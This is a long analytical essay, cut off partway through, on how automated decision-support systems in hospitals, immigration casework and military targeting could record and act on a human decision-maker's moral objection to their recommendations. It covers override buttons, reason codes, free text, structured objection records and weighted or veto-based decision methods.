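# Can automated decision-support systems represent moral objections from human decision-makers?

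## Moral objections and decision-support systems

A decision-support system is software that scores, ranks or recommends, and leaves the formal decision to a person. Hospitals use them to judge which patients are ready to go home, employers to shortlist applicants, and armed forces to assess targets. The decision-maker is the person who receives the recommendation and must act on it, such as a nurse, recruiter or officer, not the patient, applicant or civilian whom the decision affects.

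A decision-maker overrides a decision-support system by deciding against its recommendation, whatever the reason. Often the decision-maker thinks the software has made a mistake. But a decision-maker can also have a moral objection, accepting the facts and the prediction but still holding that following the recommendation would be wrong. A system that records only the override cannot distinguish these two reasons. Whether a system could record the distinction and use it depends partly on the technology and partly on what "representing" an objection means.

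### From data to decision

Poszler and Lange (2024), in *The impact of intelligent decision-support systems on humans' ethical decision-making*, treat decision-support systems as a broad class of programs that help people apply data, models and knowledge to problems that have no set method of solution. The older ones are expert systems, which pass on specialists' rules. The newer ones use machine learning and turn data into advice in several steps.

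A model for intensive care illustrates the steps. Wu, Shirley and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring timely and safe discharge from ICU*, trained it on data from 17,852 admissions at the Cleveland Clinic. Its inputs were 26 routinely recorded variables, including vital signs, laboratory results and ventilator use. From these, it computed hourly the probability that a patient could leave intensive care without dying or returning within 72 hours. To turn this probability into advice, somebody has to pick a threshold above which the patient counts as ready. With a threshold of 0.90, the model marked patients as ready about 5 hours before the physicians did, and with 0.85, about 9 hours before. The researchers ran the model on past records, so it didn't advise anyone. In live use, physicians would make the final decision, which at this hospital they did every morning at 8:30.

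The data can't determine which threshold is right. A lower threshold frees beds sooner but leaves discharged patients a smaller safety margin, so whoever sets it is trading one person's safety against another's access to a bed. Zeiser (2024) makes the point more generally in *Owning Decisions*, distinguishing descriptive systems, which supply information, from prescriptive ones, which suggest an action. A prescriptive system presupposes value judgements that its user may not share. Zeiser imagines a recruiter who follows a ranking of applicants without understanding how it weighs experience against diversity. The recruiter formally makes the decision, but it reflects values she never endorsed.

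*Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, sets out which programs are exempt from regulation as medical devices. To qualify, a program must inform a health professional's judgement without replacing or directing it, and the professional, who may be a registered nurse, can combine the recommendation with other factors they know of. They must also be able to review the basis for the recommendation, so the exemption does not cover software for critical, time-sensitive decisions, where they would probably lack the time. Under this guidance, moral considerations can enter through the professional, such as a nurse who objects to a recommendation, but the software is not required to represent the objection.

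### The discharge example

A hypothetical hospital tool scores patients' readiness for discharge from 0 to 100 and recommends discharge at 70 or above. A newly widowed patient scores 78. The nurse who must act on the recommendation accepts that discharge is medically safe, but thinks it is wrong to send her home alone that night.

In *Which Reasons Do Doctors, Nurses, and Patients Have for Hospital Discharge?*, Ubbink, Tump and colleagues (2014) followed 426 patients at a Dutch university hospital and listed every reason that affected when they could leave. These included the patient's situation at home, transport, paperwork and whether a new admission needed the bed. The researchers marked each reason red or green, and in theory a patient could go once everything was green. Even so, about a third of the adults who returned a questionnaire felt that staff had taken too little account of their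 personal situation and the help they would need. A nurse may still worry about sending a widow home even if the home passes such a check because it has heating, food and a working telephone.

Moral objections may leave little trace in medical records. Wu's team reviewed charts to find out why some patients stayed in intensive care after the team's model rated them ready to leave. The reasons included pending procedures, data errors, physicians who wanted to watch a patient a little longer, and waits for a bed elsewhere. No category covered moral reservations. The nearest entry was a pending conversation about the goals of care, which the reviewers classified as clinical necessity. A chart review can find only what somebody wrote in the chart, so the physicians may have had moral reservations that they didn't record.

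### Four kinds of disagreement

People can disagree without anyone having made a mistake. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, point out that people may legitimately rank values differently, and that different kinds of disagreement need different handling. Uncertainty about a fact calls for inquiry, competing proposals call for deliberation, and conflicting interests may call for negotiation. The nurse's override could come from any of these four kinds of disagreement, and the software would have to treat each differently.

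If the nurse thinks 78 is too high because the tool used a blood pressure reading from before the patient's last dizzy spell, the dispute is factual. The remedy is to check and correct the reading, then compute the score again. If the new score is 64, the dispute is over. Some disagreements in the intensive care study were also factual. The model had rated patients as ready while they were on dialysis, drugs to support blood pressure or high levels of oxygen, and the reviewers attributed this to errors in data collection.

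In the example as it stands, though, better data would not resolve the objection, because the nurse does not dispute the score of 78 or the general practice of discharging patients at 70. The nurse objects only to applying the rule to this patient tonight, which makes this a moral exception. Courts have an established way of handling similar exceptions. As Holton (2012) explains in *Modeling Legal Rules*, a common-law court that finds that routinely applying a rule would cause an injustice is likely to "distinguish" the case, while conceding that it appears to fall under the rule as currently understood. The equivalent response from the discharge tool would be to suspend its recommendation for this patient without changing the score or the threshold. Lowering her score to 65 would also keep her in bed, but it would falsify a medical estimate that the next shift will rely on.

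A designer might reply, with some justification, that the case only shows that the tool lacked an input. *Impact of Social Risk Screening on Discharge Care Processes and Postdischarge Outcomes* used an eight-item questionnaire in which patients rate their own readiness to leave, and one of its four dimensions is expected support. Kocar, Rieger and colleagues (2026), in *Standard-of-care vs. machine learning-recommended discharge destinations for geriatric surgical inpatients*, considered "living alone" as an input to a model that recommends where older patients should go after surgery. The model's recommendations matched those of expert geriatricians for 82% of 169 patients, compared with 73% for the hospital's ordinary decisions. A tool with such an input might well have scored the widow lower, and would probably be a better tool.

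But the new input turns the nurse's concern into a prediction about how the widow will cope, and the objection doesn't rest on that prediction. She might cope perfectly well, and it could still be wrong to leave her by herself that night. Having the software pass its doubtful cases to a person doesn't help either. Kocar's team plans to send a geriatrician the 15% of cases in which the model is least certain, but the model may be very certain about the widow. Designers can keep adding inputs, but whether they could list all the relevant circumstances in advance is an old dispute about rules in general. H. L. A. Hart, whose view Holton discusses in *The Exception Proves the Rule*, claimed that the exceptions to legal rules cannot be stated exhaustively.

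The nurse might instead object whoever the patient was, because the hospital bought the tool to empty beds faster and the nurse thinks no ward should discharge people on that basis. Keeping the widow overnight would not answer this objection of principle, because it applies equally to tomorrow's patients. It has to reach the people who chose the goal, and they are seldom on the ward in the evening. Poszler and Lange call a system "heteronomous" when its programmers fix the values behind its recommendations, and "participatory" when its users do. The discharge tool, as described, gives the nurse no say in what counts as ready for discharge. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* argues that the designers of systems that recommend treatment must set values on which people widely disagree, and warns of "machine paternalism", the acceptance of a narrow, disputed or implicit set of values.

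A nurse may also decline to carry out the discharge personally, whether or not somebody else does it. This is conscientious refusal. *Conscience at the End of Life* describes its purest form as avoiding wrongdoing oneself without obstructing others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conscience* likewise notes that health workers who refuse a procedure usually have no wish to stop colleagues from performing it. The natural response is to give the task to another nurse and let the recommendation stand. That response would be useless to a nurse with a moral exception, because the widow would still go home alone, which is what the nurse thought wrong.

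A system that reassigns tasks would also need to distinguish conscientious refusal from other reasons for not taking part. For example, a nurse may hand over a discharge because the shift is ending or the procedure is unfamiliar. *Conscientious objection in euthanasia and assisted suicide*, a review of the ethical literature, separates refusals based on deep moral or religious conviction from those with technical, professional or personal causes. It also reports a concern that treating them as the same could excuse negligence, including the abandonment of patients.

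A nurse can hold several of these positions at once. A system that can record only one of them would close the case after addressing just part of the complaint.

### The parts of an objection

A full representation of the nurse's objection would need at least five parts. One is the content, meaning the act that the nurse thinks is wrong. The nurse objects to sending this patient home *alone* and *tonight*. The exact wording matters because "alone" suggests that a relative could stay with her, and "tonight" suggests that she could have a bed until morning. A record that holds only "discharge declined" omits both details.

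The ground of an objection is the reason the act would be wrong, and it can vary while the content stays the same. Two nurses might both want the widow to stay, one because she thinks a night alone so soon after a death would be cruel, and the other because she thinks the hospital should respect the widow's request to remain. If the widow's sister offers to take her in, that may satisfy the first nurse but not the second. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports an experiment based on the same distinction. One artificial adviser recommends the option that a person's values favour, but argues for it from a value the person ranks lower; another argues from the person's preferred value but recommends the opposite option. People can evidently agree with a decision but not the reasons for it, or with the reasons but not the decision, so a system cannot infer one kind of agreement from the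 other.

There is a practical case for recording the reason for an objection as well as the objection itself. *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* (2025) distinguishes the fact that well-informed people disagree, which is often a reason for less confidence, from what they say when they disagree, which can itself be evidence. If nurses overrode a hospital's discharge tool more and more often, the hospital might become less sure of the tool, but it would need the nurses' reasons to know what to investigate.

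An objection's scope is the set of patients it covers and how long it applies. It might cover this widow, every newly bereaved patient, or every patient whom the tool scores, and the nurse's sentence could fit any of these. Mirsky and colleagues similarly observe that people's feedback to AI agents may concern a particular action, a mistaken guess about the person's goal, a general preference, or the limits of acceptable help. A system that confuses these will learn the wrong thing from the feedback. The nurse's objection was also limited to "tonight", so software that still applies it a week later misrepresents what the nurse said.

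The system must also record who holds the objection. The objection is the nurse's, and the patient and the rest of the ward may not share it. Mirsky's group says a model of people should distinguish, among other things, whose belief it contains, what supports attributing the belief to them, and whether it is still current. They add that merging several people's positions into a single recommendation can hide whose priorities it favors.

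The last part, how strongly the objection should count, is the hardest to fill in. A rating from the nurse, say from 1 to 10, would measure conviction rather than the merit of the objection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same split in the debate over conscientious objection in medicine. Some philosophers would have objectors give reasons and submit them to scrutiny, while others look for proof that the belief is deep and sincere, though it is unclear that any test could reliably establish this. An appeal to conscience does not usually add to the moral case for an act, but it may give others a reason to respect the person who makes it. So the nurse can report how strongly they feel, but somebody has to decide how much weight the objection gets, and whether it is weighed against other considerations or blocks the discharge outright.

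### Three senses of "represent"

People who ask whether software can represent a moral objection may have any of three things in mind.

The weakest kind of representation is storage, which means the system keeps the objection in a form that a later reader can recover, ideally with all five parts. Free text can do this if the nurse has time to write it. If the nurse can explain an override only by choosing from a fixed menu, much of the objection may be lost.

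In a stronger sense, representing an objection requires the system to reason with what it has stored. It would have to infer that the objection lapses if the widow's sister comes to stay, since the widow would no longer be alone, and that the same objection might apply to a second bereaved patient with a score of 81. It would also have to detect when it cannot express what the nurse is trying to convey, a requirement that Mirsky and colleagues set for agents that learn from people. A text field meets none of these requirements.

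In the remaining sense, a system represents an objection if the objection changes the outcome. For the system itself to do this, its result has to depend on what the objection is. An ordinary override that lets the widow keep her bed does not qualify, because the nurse changed the outcome and the software would have responded the same way if the nurse had disputed a fact or clicked by accident. The tool might instead withdraw its recommendation for the night, hold the discharge until a named person has answered the nurse, or offer a bed until morning as an option. The nurse should also be able to see how the objection changed the conclusion.

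An objection can be represented in some of these senses but not others, and most combinations are possible. A hospital can archive every objection and act on none. A program can trace the consequences of an objection flawlessly and still display "discharge". A patient can stay the night because of an objection that nobody wrote down, which helps her but not the next widow in her situation. This report therefore assesses the tools, methods and laws in the following sections against all three senses.

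## Override controls and reason fields

A decision-maker can tell a decision-support system only as much as its controls allow. The simplest controls are two buttons, to accept or reject a recommendation. Designers may add a way to place the case on hold, a menu of reasons, a text box or a structured form. Each addition lets the decision-maker express more of an objection but takes more time to use, so staff on a busy hospital ward may skip it. Whatever the decision-maker enters becomes part of the override record, the stored data on who departed from which recommendation, when and why.

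### Accept or reject

If the discharge tool has only two buttons, the nurse can press "reject" and the widow keeps her bed. The software can log the nurse's name, the time, the score of 78 and the disagreement, but not the reason for it.

"Accept" is just as ambiguous. A nurse may think the discharge is wrong but accept it anyway, perhaps because an emergency patient is waiting for the bed. The record then shows agreement. A hospital that counts rejections to measure how often staff object will miss every objection that ended in compliance.

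Two buttons are at least quick to use, which matters most with weapons. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes how an operator might override an armed robot. The robot is not strictly a decision-support system, because it could fire without a person's approval. The design is still useful here because it specifies what an operator must do to make the robot fire or to stop it from firing.

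The robot in this design has two sets of rules. Prohibitions come mainly from the laws of war, such as the ban on attacking religious and cultural sites. Obligations come from the mission's rules of engagement and define which targets the robot must attack. A component called the ethical governor permits firing only if at least one obligation applies and no prohibition does. The operator's override reverses the governor's setting, so the robot may fire if the governor permits it or the operator overrides, but not both (an "exclusive or" in logic).

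| Governor's setting | Does the operator override? | Final setting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not fire | No | Do not fire | The robot holds its fire |
| Do not fire | Yes | May fire | The operator forces the robot to fire against the governor's ethical advice |
| May fire | No | May fire | The robot is obliged to fire |
| May fire | Yes | Do not fire | The operator stops the robot from firing |

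The logic treats stopping and forcing alike, but the procedures are very different. A single operator can stop the robot at once from the console if they consider the target inappropriate "for whatever reasons". The screen shows which obligations the operator is neglecting, but they don't have to go through any explanation first.

To force the robot to fire, the operator must first look at every prohibition that the shot might violate and tick them off one by one. Each comes with an explanation, any expert opinion on similar cases and, on request, the relevant law. A second authorised person, ideally the operator's immediate superior, must then send a separate coded approval. The system immediately notifies higher authorities and also sends a log to military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin and colleagues expect the prospect of that message to make operators think harder. They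 also suggest that it may be wise to leave out forced firing, so that the system can err only by not firing.

The design puts nearly all the effort on the override that could kill someone unlawfully. This seems right as a default, although a mistaken stop can also lead to deaths, for example if the robot was defending soldiers under attack.

Pressing stop puts a moral objection into effect immediately but doesn't record the objection. One of the team's test scenarios was based on a 2006 incident in which the US military declined to bomb Taliban fighters who had gathered in a cemetery. In that scenario, the protection of cultural property already prohibited an attack. If the fighters had instead left the protected area with the coffin, the governor would have permitted fire, but an operator might have thought it wrong to attack a burial party and pressed stop. The system could record which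 obligation the operator set aside, but it could not distinguish this stop from one made because the operator noticed that a supposed rifle was a shovel.

The article describes no field for the operator's own reason, even for forced shots. The log is more informative for forced shots, because it can identify the prohibition that the operator ticked off. But ticking the box only acknowledges the violation and doesn't explain it. An operator who broke the rule to prevent a massacre would tick the same box as one who broke it out of revenge. In this design, almost all explanation goes from the machine to the operator.

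An operator can also object before the mission starts. The prototype prompts the operator to accept each obligation in turn and finally to type their name to take responsibility. An operator who will not accept an obligation cannot continue. Operators can therefore refuse on grounds of conscience by taking no part, but again the system doesn't prompt them for a reason. The researchers had built only part of the advisor, and they tested the briefing with an experimenter who played an inexperienced user, so their results don't show how real operators would use the overrides.

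### Placing a case on hold

A hold button lets a decision-maker postpone the decision, often so that someone else can look at the case. The nurse could use it to keep the widow on the ward until a doctor or senior nurse has considered the problem.

The UK Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases tool (IPIC) has a hold button. The tool applies fixed rules to immigration records and recommends people for particular actions. The Home Office has told inspectors that these include voluntary departure and detention when a person reports to the authorities. It describes IPIC as a way of finding the next case to work on, and denies using it to decide whether someone gets bail or leave to remain. *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026) lists IPIC among the AI tools that Britain is trialling or using in its immigration system, although the Home Office says that, unlike a machine-learning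 model, IPIC was not trained on data.

Much of what is publicly known about IPIC comes from *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office*, a legal complaint by the London campaign group Privacy International. The complaint draws on training manuals and other documents that the group and others obtained through freedom of information requests. The tool's data can include a person's nationality, address, criminal record, detention history and markers of vulnerability. The Home Office's main casework database, for example, has markers for a known suicide attempt and for certified mental illness.

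A caseworker who opens a recommendation can accept it, reject it or place it on hold. The Home Office's *IPIC* (2023), a user guide for teams that deal with people who must report regularly, requires caseworkers to check the person's file in the main casework systems before choosing. Caseworkers who place a case on hold must give a reason. In the version for people whose applications under the EU Settlement Scheme failed, the reasons include "escalate to manager", "file requested" and "other".

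The option to escalate is valuable to a caseworker with a moral objection. For example, a caseworker may agree that a man meets the rule for detention but think it would be wrong to detain him while his daughter is in intensive care. With only two buttons and no option to escalate, the caseworker would have to decide alone. With a hold, the caseworker can bring in a manager, who may have the authority to make an exception. But the manager could not tell from the code "escalate to manager" that the problem is a moral one, because a caseworker who merely found the file confusing could choose the same code.

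A hold is also only temporary, according to the training materials for one set of IPIC rules, and the case stays on hold until someone accepts or rejects it. Rejection, however, can last too long. After rejecting a case, the caseworker has to update other databases so that IPIC does not recommend the same person for the same action again. This makes sense if the person should never have been on the list, but the caseworker in the example wants to spare the man only while his daughter is in hospital, which may be two weeks. They need a hold with an end date and a reason attached.

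The available options may also exclude the outcome the objector wants. The Home Office says that until August 2023 it used a separate tool to review whether people on immigration bail should continue to wear GPS ankle tags. According to Privacy International, this tool could recommend keeping the tag or switching to a handheld tracking device, but not ending the tracking. A caseworker who thought it wrong to track the person at all had no matching recommendation to accept, and the tool generated no standard form for that decision. The standard text on its forms also stated that the tool had already considered proportionality, meaning whether tracking was an excessive intrusion. A caseworker who used the form unchanged would have put their name to a moral judgement they might never have made.

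For about three months in 2023, the ministry used this tool for every quarterly review. It ended tracking altogether in 0.9% of the 1,768 reviews it carried out in that period. Privacy International takes the low figure as evidence of superficial human review. This is weak evidence by itself, since the figure would also be low if continued tracking was justified in nearly every case. The missing option is a more direct problem, because it would make an objection of principle hard to express no matter how many caseworkers held one.

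### Reason codes

A reason code is an entry that a decision-maker chooses from a fixed menu to explain an override. Codes take a second or two to enter, and an organisation can count them across thousands of cases. Their weakness is that somebody has to write the menu in advance.

IPIC's users must tick at least one reason when they reject a recommendation. The Home Office blacked out every reason except "reason not listed" before releasing the manuals, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of the hidden ones covers a moral objection. Probably none does, because the reasons are there "to assist in identifying issues in the business rules and/or data", according to the training materials, and a caseworker with a moral objection may find no fault in either.

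The ministry's own evaluation found that users chose "not listed" disproportionately often, and recommended changing the list. These rejections were not necessarily moral, since the menu may have lacked codes for ordinary facts. But a caseworker with a moral objection would probably have chosen the same category, where nobody could count the objection separately.

Hospitals have much more experience with reason codes, because their prescribing software interrupts doctors with warnings and often prompts them for a reason when they override one. In *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (2019), Wright, McEvoy and colleagues collected the menus of override reasons from ten sites across the United States and found 177 different reasons. One site offered only three, and another offered 100, including some that had nothing to do with drug interactions.

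The researchers sorted the reasons into twelve categories. Three accounted for 78% of overrides: the doctor would monitor the patient or take precautions, the interaction was not clinically significant, or the benefit outweighed the risk. If any menus had codes for patients' wishes or moral concerns, those codes made up at most part of the remaining 22%.

The true share of overrides that involve values could be higher, because "benefit outweighs risk" can include a value judgement. One doctor might choose it for a dying patient who would rather be free of pain than avoid a small risk of bleeding. Another might choose it because a trial found that the two drugs together prevent more deaths than they cause. Both overrides would get the same code. But drug interaction warnings mostly concern pharmacology, so moral objections are probably rarer there than in decisions about discharge or detention.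 The figures are better evidence of what menus usually capture than of how often clinicians have moral reasons.

Some menus have a code for the patient's wishes, such as "patient declined", which is common in reminders about vaccines and screening. This is useful, but it doesn't show whether the clinician thought it would be wrong to press the point or would happily have gone ahead.

For the widow, a typical menu might offer "clinical deterioration", "awaiting transport", "social circumstances" and "other". The nurse would probably choose "social circumstances". The code is accurate but incomplete. It would put her in the same group as a patient whose heating has broken down, and a manager who saw a rise in this code might hire more home carers. It also omits that the nurse objects to her being alone, and that this objection ends in the morning.

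The hospital could add a code called "moral objection". That would separate the nurse's override from complaints about accuracy and let the hospital see which wards used the code most. But no one could learn from the code alone what was wrong or what to do about it.

### Free text

With a text box, the nurse can write, "Widowed on Sunday, nobody at home. Fit for discharge but I don't think we should send her back alone tonight." In about twenty words, the nurse has recorded the act they object to, its moral context and its time limit, and made clear that they accept the medical assessment. No menu of reasonable length could record all of this. Staff on the next shift can also read the note without training.

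Making the reason field compulsory does not guarantee a useful answer. In *Reasons provided by prescribers when overriding drug-drug interaction alerts*, Grizzle, Mahmood and colleagues (2007) studied 291,890 overrides at six US veterans' medical centres. Prescribers had to give a reason when they overrode the most serious warnings, yet 53% of the responses fell into the category "no reason provided". The researchers judged only 20% of the reasons for these overrides to be useful to the pharmacists who checked the orders.

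IPIC's on-screen label and the Home Office's guide differ on whether the text box is compulsory. The label describes the further detail as optional. The guide requires anyone who selects "reason not listed" to explain the rejection, and says details are desirable whichever reason they tick. A hurried caseworker will presumably go by the label.

Even good comments have no effect until somebody reads them, and large organisations collect more than anyone can read. In *Cranky comments* (2019), Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues tested ways of finding the important ones. They took 120 alert rules from one health system, each with at least ten override comments, and judged from a sample of the comments that 62 of the rules were broken. They then tried to rank the rules automatically. Ranking by number of comments did no better than chance. Searching for words that suggest annoyance did much better,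 with 16 broken rules in its top 20. A statistical classifier trained on sample comments had 17 in its top 20.

A crude word search could find complaints that the hospital had overlooked, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to recover objections from free text. But the researchers were looking for malfunctions, and they classified rules as broken, improvable or not broken. A rule that works as intended could easily be classified as not broken even if someone objected to it on moral grounds. A search for moral objections would need different categories and probably better software, because the nurse's note about the widow contains no angry words.

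The discharge tool also cannot readily act on free text, so it would keep recommending discharge even after storing the nurse's note.

### How asking for a reason changes decisions

IPIC prompts caseworkers for an explanation when they reject a recommendation or place it on hold, but not when they accept it. Privacy International argues that this nudges them towards acceptance, particularly when the ministry is trying to clear a backlog. It also notes that, under several sets of rules, caseworkers have 20 days to change their minds about a rejection but only 5 days to withdraw an acceptance. The ministry's evaluation found that staff accepted more recommendations with IPIC than under the previous way of working.

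The Home Office's reply appears in the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), a ruling by the UK's information regulator on whether the ministry had to release more of IPIC's documentation. The ministry told the regulator that a member of staff considers every recommendation, that the caseworker always makes the final decision, and that it encourages staff to reject actions they consider inappropriate. It has no targets for how many recommendations staff should accept or reject. Accepting a recommendation doesn't carry out the action, because staff must still enter it in the main casework system.

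The regulator accepted this description, but the case was about freedom of information, so the ruling did not settle whether the human review is adequate under data protection law. Privacy International has since filed a complaint asking the regulator to examine that question. Computer Weekly reported that the complaint could lead to a ban on unlawful uses of the tool.

The reply is relevant but doesn't answer the main point, because a caseworker with no targets may still prefer the button that requires less writing. The difference in effort is smaller than it seems, though. Under the guide, caseworkers must record updates in the casework system whichever button they press, and those who accept must also book the action. The higher acceptance rate doesn't prove that there is a nudge either, since IPIC may be better than the old system at finding suitable cases. The Home Office could test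 for a nudge by removing the reason field for a random half of its caseworkers and comparing the two groups' decisions.

Medical researchers have run an experiment of this kind, in which they added a reason field instead of removing one. Meeker, Linder and colleagues reported it in *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices* (2016). Doctors often prescribe antibiotics for colds, flu and acute bronchitis, against which they usually do nothing. The researchers recruited 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles, and randomly assigned each practice to receive none, one, two or all three of the following changes for 18 months:

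- **Accountable justification:** software asked clinicians to type a reason for the antibiotic, which then appeared in the patient's medical record.
- **Suggested alternatives:** software offered other treatments before the clinician completed the order.
- **Peer comparison:** emails told clinicians how their prescribing compared with that of the best performers.

The justification prompt put clinicians in an uncomfortable position. If they left the box empty, "no justification given" went into the record, but no note appeared if they cancelled the antibiotic. *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, an earlier description of the trial's design, describes all three changes as intended to exploit irrational but predictable habits.

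In practices with none of the three changes, the rate of inappropriate prescribing fell from 24.1% to 13.1% of visits. With the justification prompt, it fell from 23.2% to 5.2%. After adjusting for the other changes and for earlier trends, the researchers estimated that the prompt had reduced inappropriate prescribing by an extra 7.0 percentage points and that peer comparison had reduced it by an extra 5.2. The effect of suggested alternatives was not statistically significant.

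The large fall in the control group means much of the improvement had other causes, perhaps including the clinicians' knowledge that they were in a study. But because the researchers assigned the prompt at random, the difference between the groups is good evidence that the prompt changed behaviour. This trial deserves more weight than a smaller pilot of the same three changes, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, which found no significant effect of any of them on these diagnoses. Inappropriate prescribing fell across the whole pilot, from 24.7% to 5.2%, which left little room for one group to do better than another.

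The same researchers followed the practices for a year after switching the prompts off. Inappropriate prescribing rose from 6.1% to 10.2% in the practices that had used the justification prompt, and fell from 14.2% to 11.8% in the control practices. This suggests that the prompt had worked more by making the prescription awkward to write than by changing clinicians' beliefs about antibiotics.

For antibiotics this is mostly good, because nearly all the prescriptions the prompt discouraged would have been useless. In the discharge example, nobody has a list of cases in which an override is always wrong. A reason field takes a minute to complete whether or not the override is wise, and it discourages people who think the minute isn't worth it or don't want to sign their name to an explanation.

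Suppose nurses on a ward override the discharge tool 100 times a year, 90 times because they misread the score and 10 times because they have a sound moral objection. The hospital then adds a compulsory reason field, and nurses no longer bother with half of the overrides of each kind. Overrides fall to 50, and the hospital may conclude that its staff have learned to use the tool properly. But five patients a year now go home in circumstances that a nurse rightly thought unacceptable, and the override record does not include these cases.

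People may well be more reluctant to record a moral objection than the average override. The nurse can select "Awaiting transport" with one click but has to type out a concern about the widow because no code fits it. That concern is also easier to dispute than a late ambulance, and a colleague may well ask why this widow should have a bed when others went home. The nurse may wonder who else will read the note, since employers can often search these records. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny, adds to these pressures.

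The effect could also be the opposite. A nurse who is convinced a discharge is cruel may be more willing to type two sentences than one who vaguely suspects the score is too high. The antibiotic trial cannot settle this because it measured how often clinicians prescribed and did not compare moral reasons with other reasons.

Removing the reason field would avoid the problem, but the system would then have only two buttons and could not represent the objection. A better solution is to separate the override from the explanation. Arkin's team lets an operator stop the robot immediately and without explaining. A discharge tool could likewise suspend the discharge as soon as the nurse presses the button, then prompt the nurse for a one-sentence reason by the end of the shift. The hospital could also ask for reasons on a random sample of acceptances, so that accepting is not always less work than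 overriding. These measures would need testing. If many nurses never wrote the sentence, the hospital would have protected its patients but learned little about why the nurses objected.

### A structured objection record

A structured record divides an objection into fields, so that software can search them and later act on them. It should cover at least the content of the objection, its ground, its scope, who holds it and how much it should count. For the widow, a completed record might look like this:

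| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | Discharge this evening (score 78, threshold 70) |
| Facts accepted | The score is correct and discharge is medically safe |
| Act objected to | Sending the patient home alone tonight |
| Ground | It would be cruel to leave her by herself so soon after a death |
| Kind of objection | Moral exception; no objection to the threshold or the tool |
| Patients covered | This patient only |
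| Ends | 9:00 tomorrow |
| What would resolve it | Someone she trusts stays with her, or she keeps the bed until morning |
| Held by | The nurse on duty; nobody has asked the patient yet |
| Effect requested | Hold the discharge until the senior nurse replies |
| Reply | *Empty until the senior nurse gives a decision and a reason* |
| In the nurse's words | "Fit for discharge but I don't think we should send her back alone tonight." |

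The field for accepted facts is important because it lets the hospital's analysts see that they have no error to correct, so they should leave the patient's score alone and not use the case to retrain the model. It also helps prevent people from answering the nurse's objection by saying that the score was right, which the nurse never disputed.

The entry under "held by" shows that the nurse's case leaves out what the widow wants. If the widow wants to sleep in her own bed, the objection looks much weaker, so the senior nurse should find out before deciding. A free-text note could easily have hidden this gap, because "I don't think we should send her back" might sound as if the nurse were speaking for the widow.

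The record contains the effect the nurse wants rather than a score for moral conviction. The senior nurse can grant or refuse the request.

Other kinds of objection would change several entries. A nurse who opposes discharging anyone on the basis of a tool meant to free up beds would list every patient under "patients covered", leave the end date blank and address the request to the managers who bought the tool. Someone refusing on grounds of conscience would request that a colleague take over.

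The form has twelve fields, and if a single text box can put people off, twelve fields would surely put off more. The software could fill in the recommendation, the names and the times, leaving the nurse to write one sentence, choose an end time and state what they want to happen. A language model could draft the remaining entries from that sentence, provided the nurse checks them. The draft might be more definite than the nurse was. For example, if the nurse wrote "we shouldn't send her home like this", meaning for one night, the model might write that the objection lasts until the patient has recovered from her grief.

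Some people know that an action is wrong before they can explain why. If the "ground" field is compulsory, they may invent a reason, and a later reader may reject the whole objection because that reason is poor. The field should therefore accept "not sure yet". Keeping the nurse's own words next to the structured entries also lets a reader check whether the form has distorted the objection.

The nurse should be able to file the record whichever button they press. If the senior nurse says no and the widow goes home that evening, the system would record no override, but it would still have the objection on file, with the name of the person who turned it down.

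## Objections as rules, vetoes and arguments

Somebody has to translate the structured record of the nurse's objection into terms that software can calculate with. Researchers have worked on methods for this since the 1960s. Some specify how much an objection counts against other considerations, while others specify when it applies or which values it depends on, but each loses part of what the nurse meant.

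### Weights

The simplest method is to treat the objection as one more criterion in a weighted average. Suppose the hospital rates every proposed discharge from 0 to 10 on four criteria and recommends discharge if the weighted average is at least 6. The nurse rates one criterion, company at home, by how humane it would be to leave the patient with whatever company they would have that night.

| Criterion | Weight | Widow's rating |
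|---|---|---|
| Medical safety | 0.4 | 9 |
| Follow-up care | 0.2 | 8 |
| Another patient's need for the bed | 0.2 | 9 |
| Company at home | 0.2 | 1 |

The widow's average is 7.2, so the tool recommends discharge. If the nurse lowers the 1 to a 0, the lowest possible rating, the average is still 7.0 and the tool still recommends discharge, because the ratings on the other criteria are high enough to offset the 0.

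The hospital could double the weight for company to 0.4 and cut the other weights to 0.3, 0.15 and 0.15. The widow's average would then fall to 5.65 and she would stay in hospital. But the new weights apply to everyone, including a man with a large, affectionate family who rates 2 for medical safety, 6 for follow-up care, 9 for need for the bed and 10 for company. His average would rise from 5.8, which keeps him in hospital, to 6.85, so the tool would send him home while he is still seriously ill.

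This happens because a high rating on one criterion makes up for a low rating on another. *Is there an Ethical Operational Research?* (Bellenguez, Brauner and Tsoukiàs, 2022) points out that adding up effects assumes they can be measured on a common scale and traded against each other. If the client doesn't accept this assumption, the analyst shouldn't use the method. The nurse probably doesn't accept it. Another patient's need is a good reason to free the bed, but it doesn't make the widow's night alone less cruel.

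### Vetoes

A veto blocks an option no matter how well it scores otherwise. The prohibitions in Arkin's armed robot are all-or-nothing vetoes. The ELECTRE methods, a family of techniques for decisions with several criteria, also allow vetoes that depend on how badly an option does. Bernard Roy founded the family in the 1960s, and *ELECTRE Methods* (Figueira, Greco and colleagues, 2010) lists applications from water management to recruitment.

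One branch of the family sorts options into acceptable and unacceptable by comparing each with a minimum standard. As Bouyssou, Marchant and Pirlot (2020), in *A theoretical look at Electre Tri-nB and related sorting models*, explain, an option has to pass two tests:

1. Enough weighted criteria favour the option. The weights of the criteria on which it meets the standard must add up to at least a chosen level, λ.
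2. No criterion counts too strongly against it. The option must not fall short of the standard on any criterion by more than that criterion's veto threshold.

Let *g* be the option's rating on a criterion, *p* the standard, *w* the weight and *v* the veto threshold. Ignoring the small margins that the full method allows for imprecise ratings, the option is acceptable if the weights *w* of the criteria where *g* ≥ *p* add up to at least λ, and *p* − *g* ≤ *v* on every criterion.

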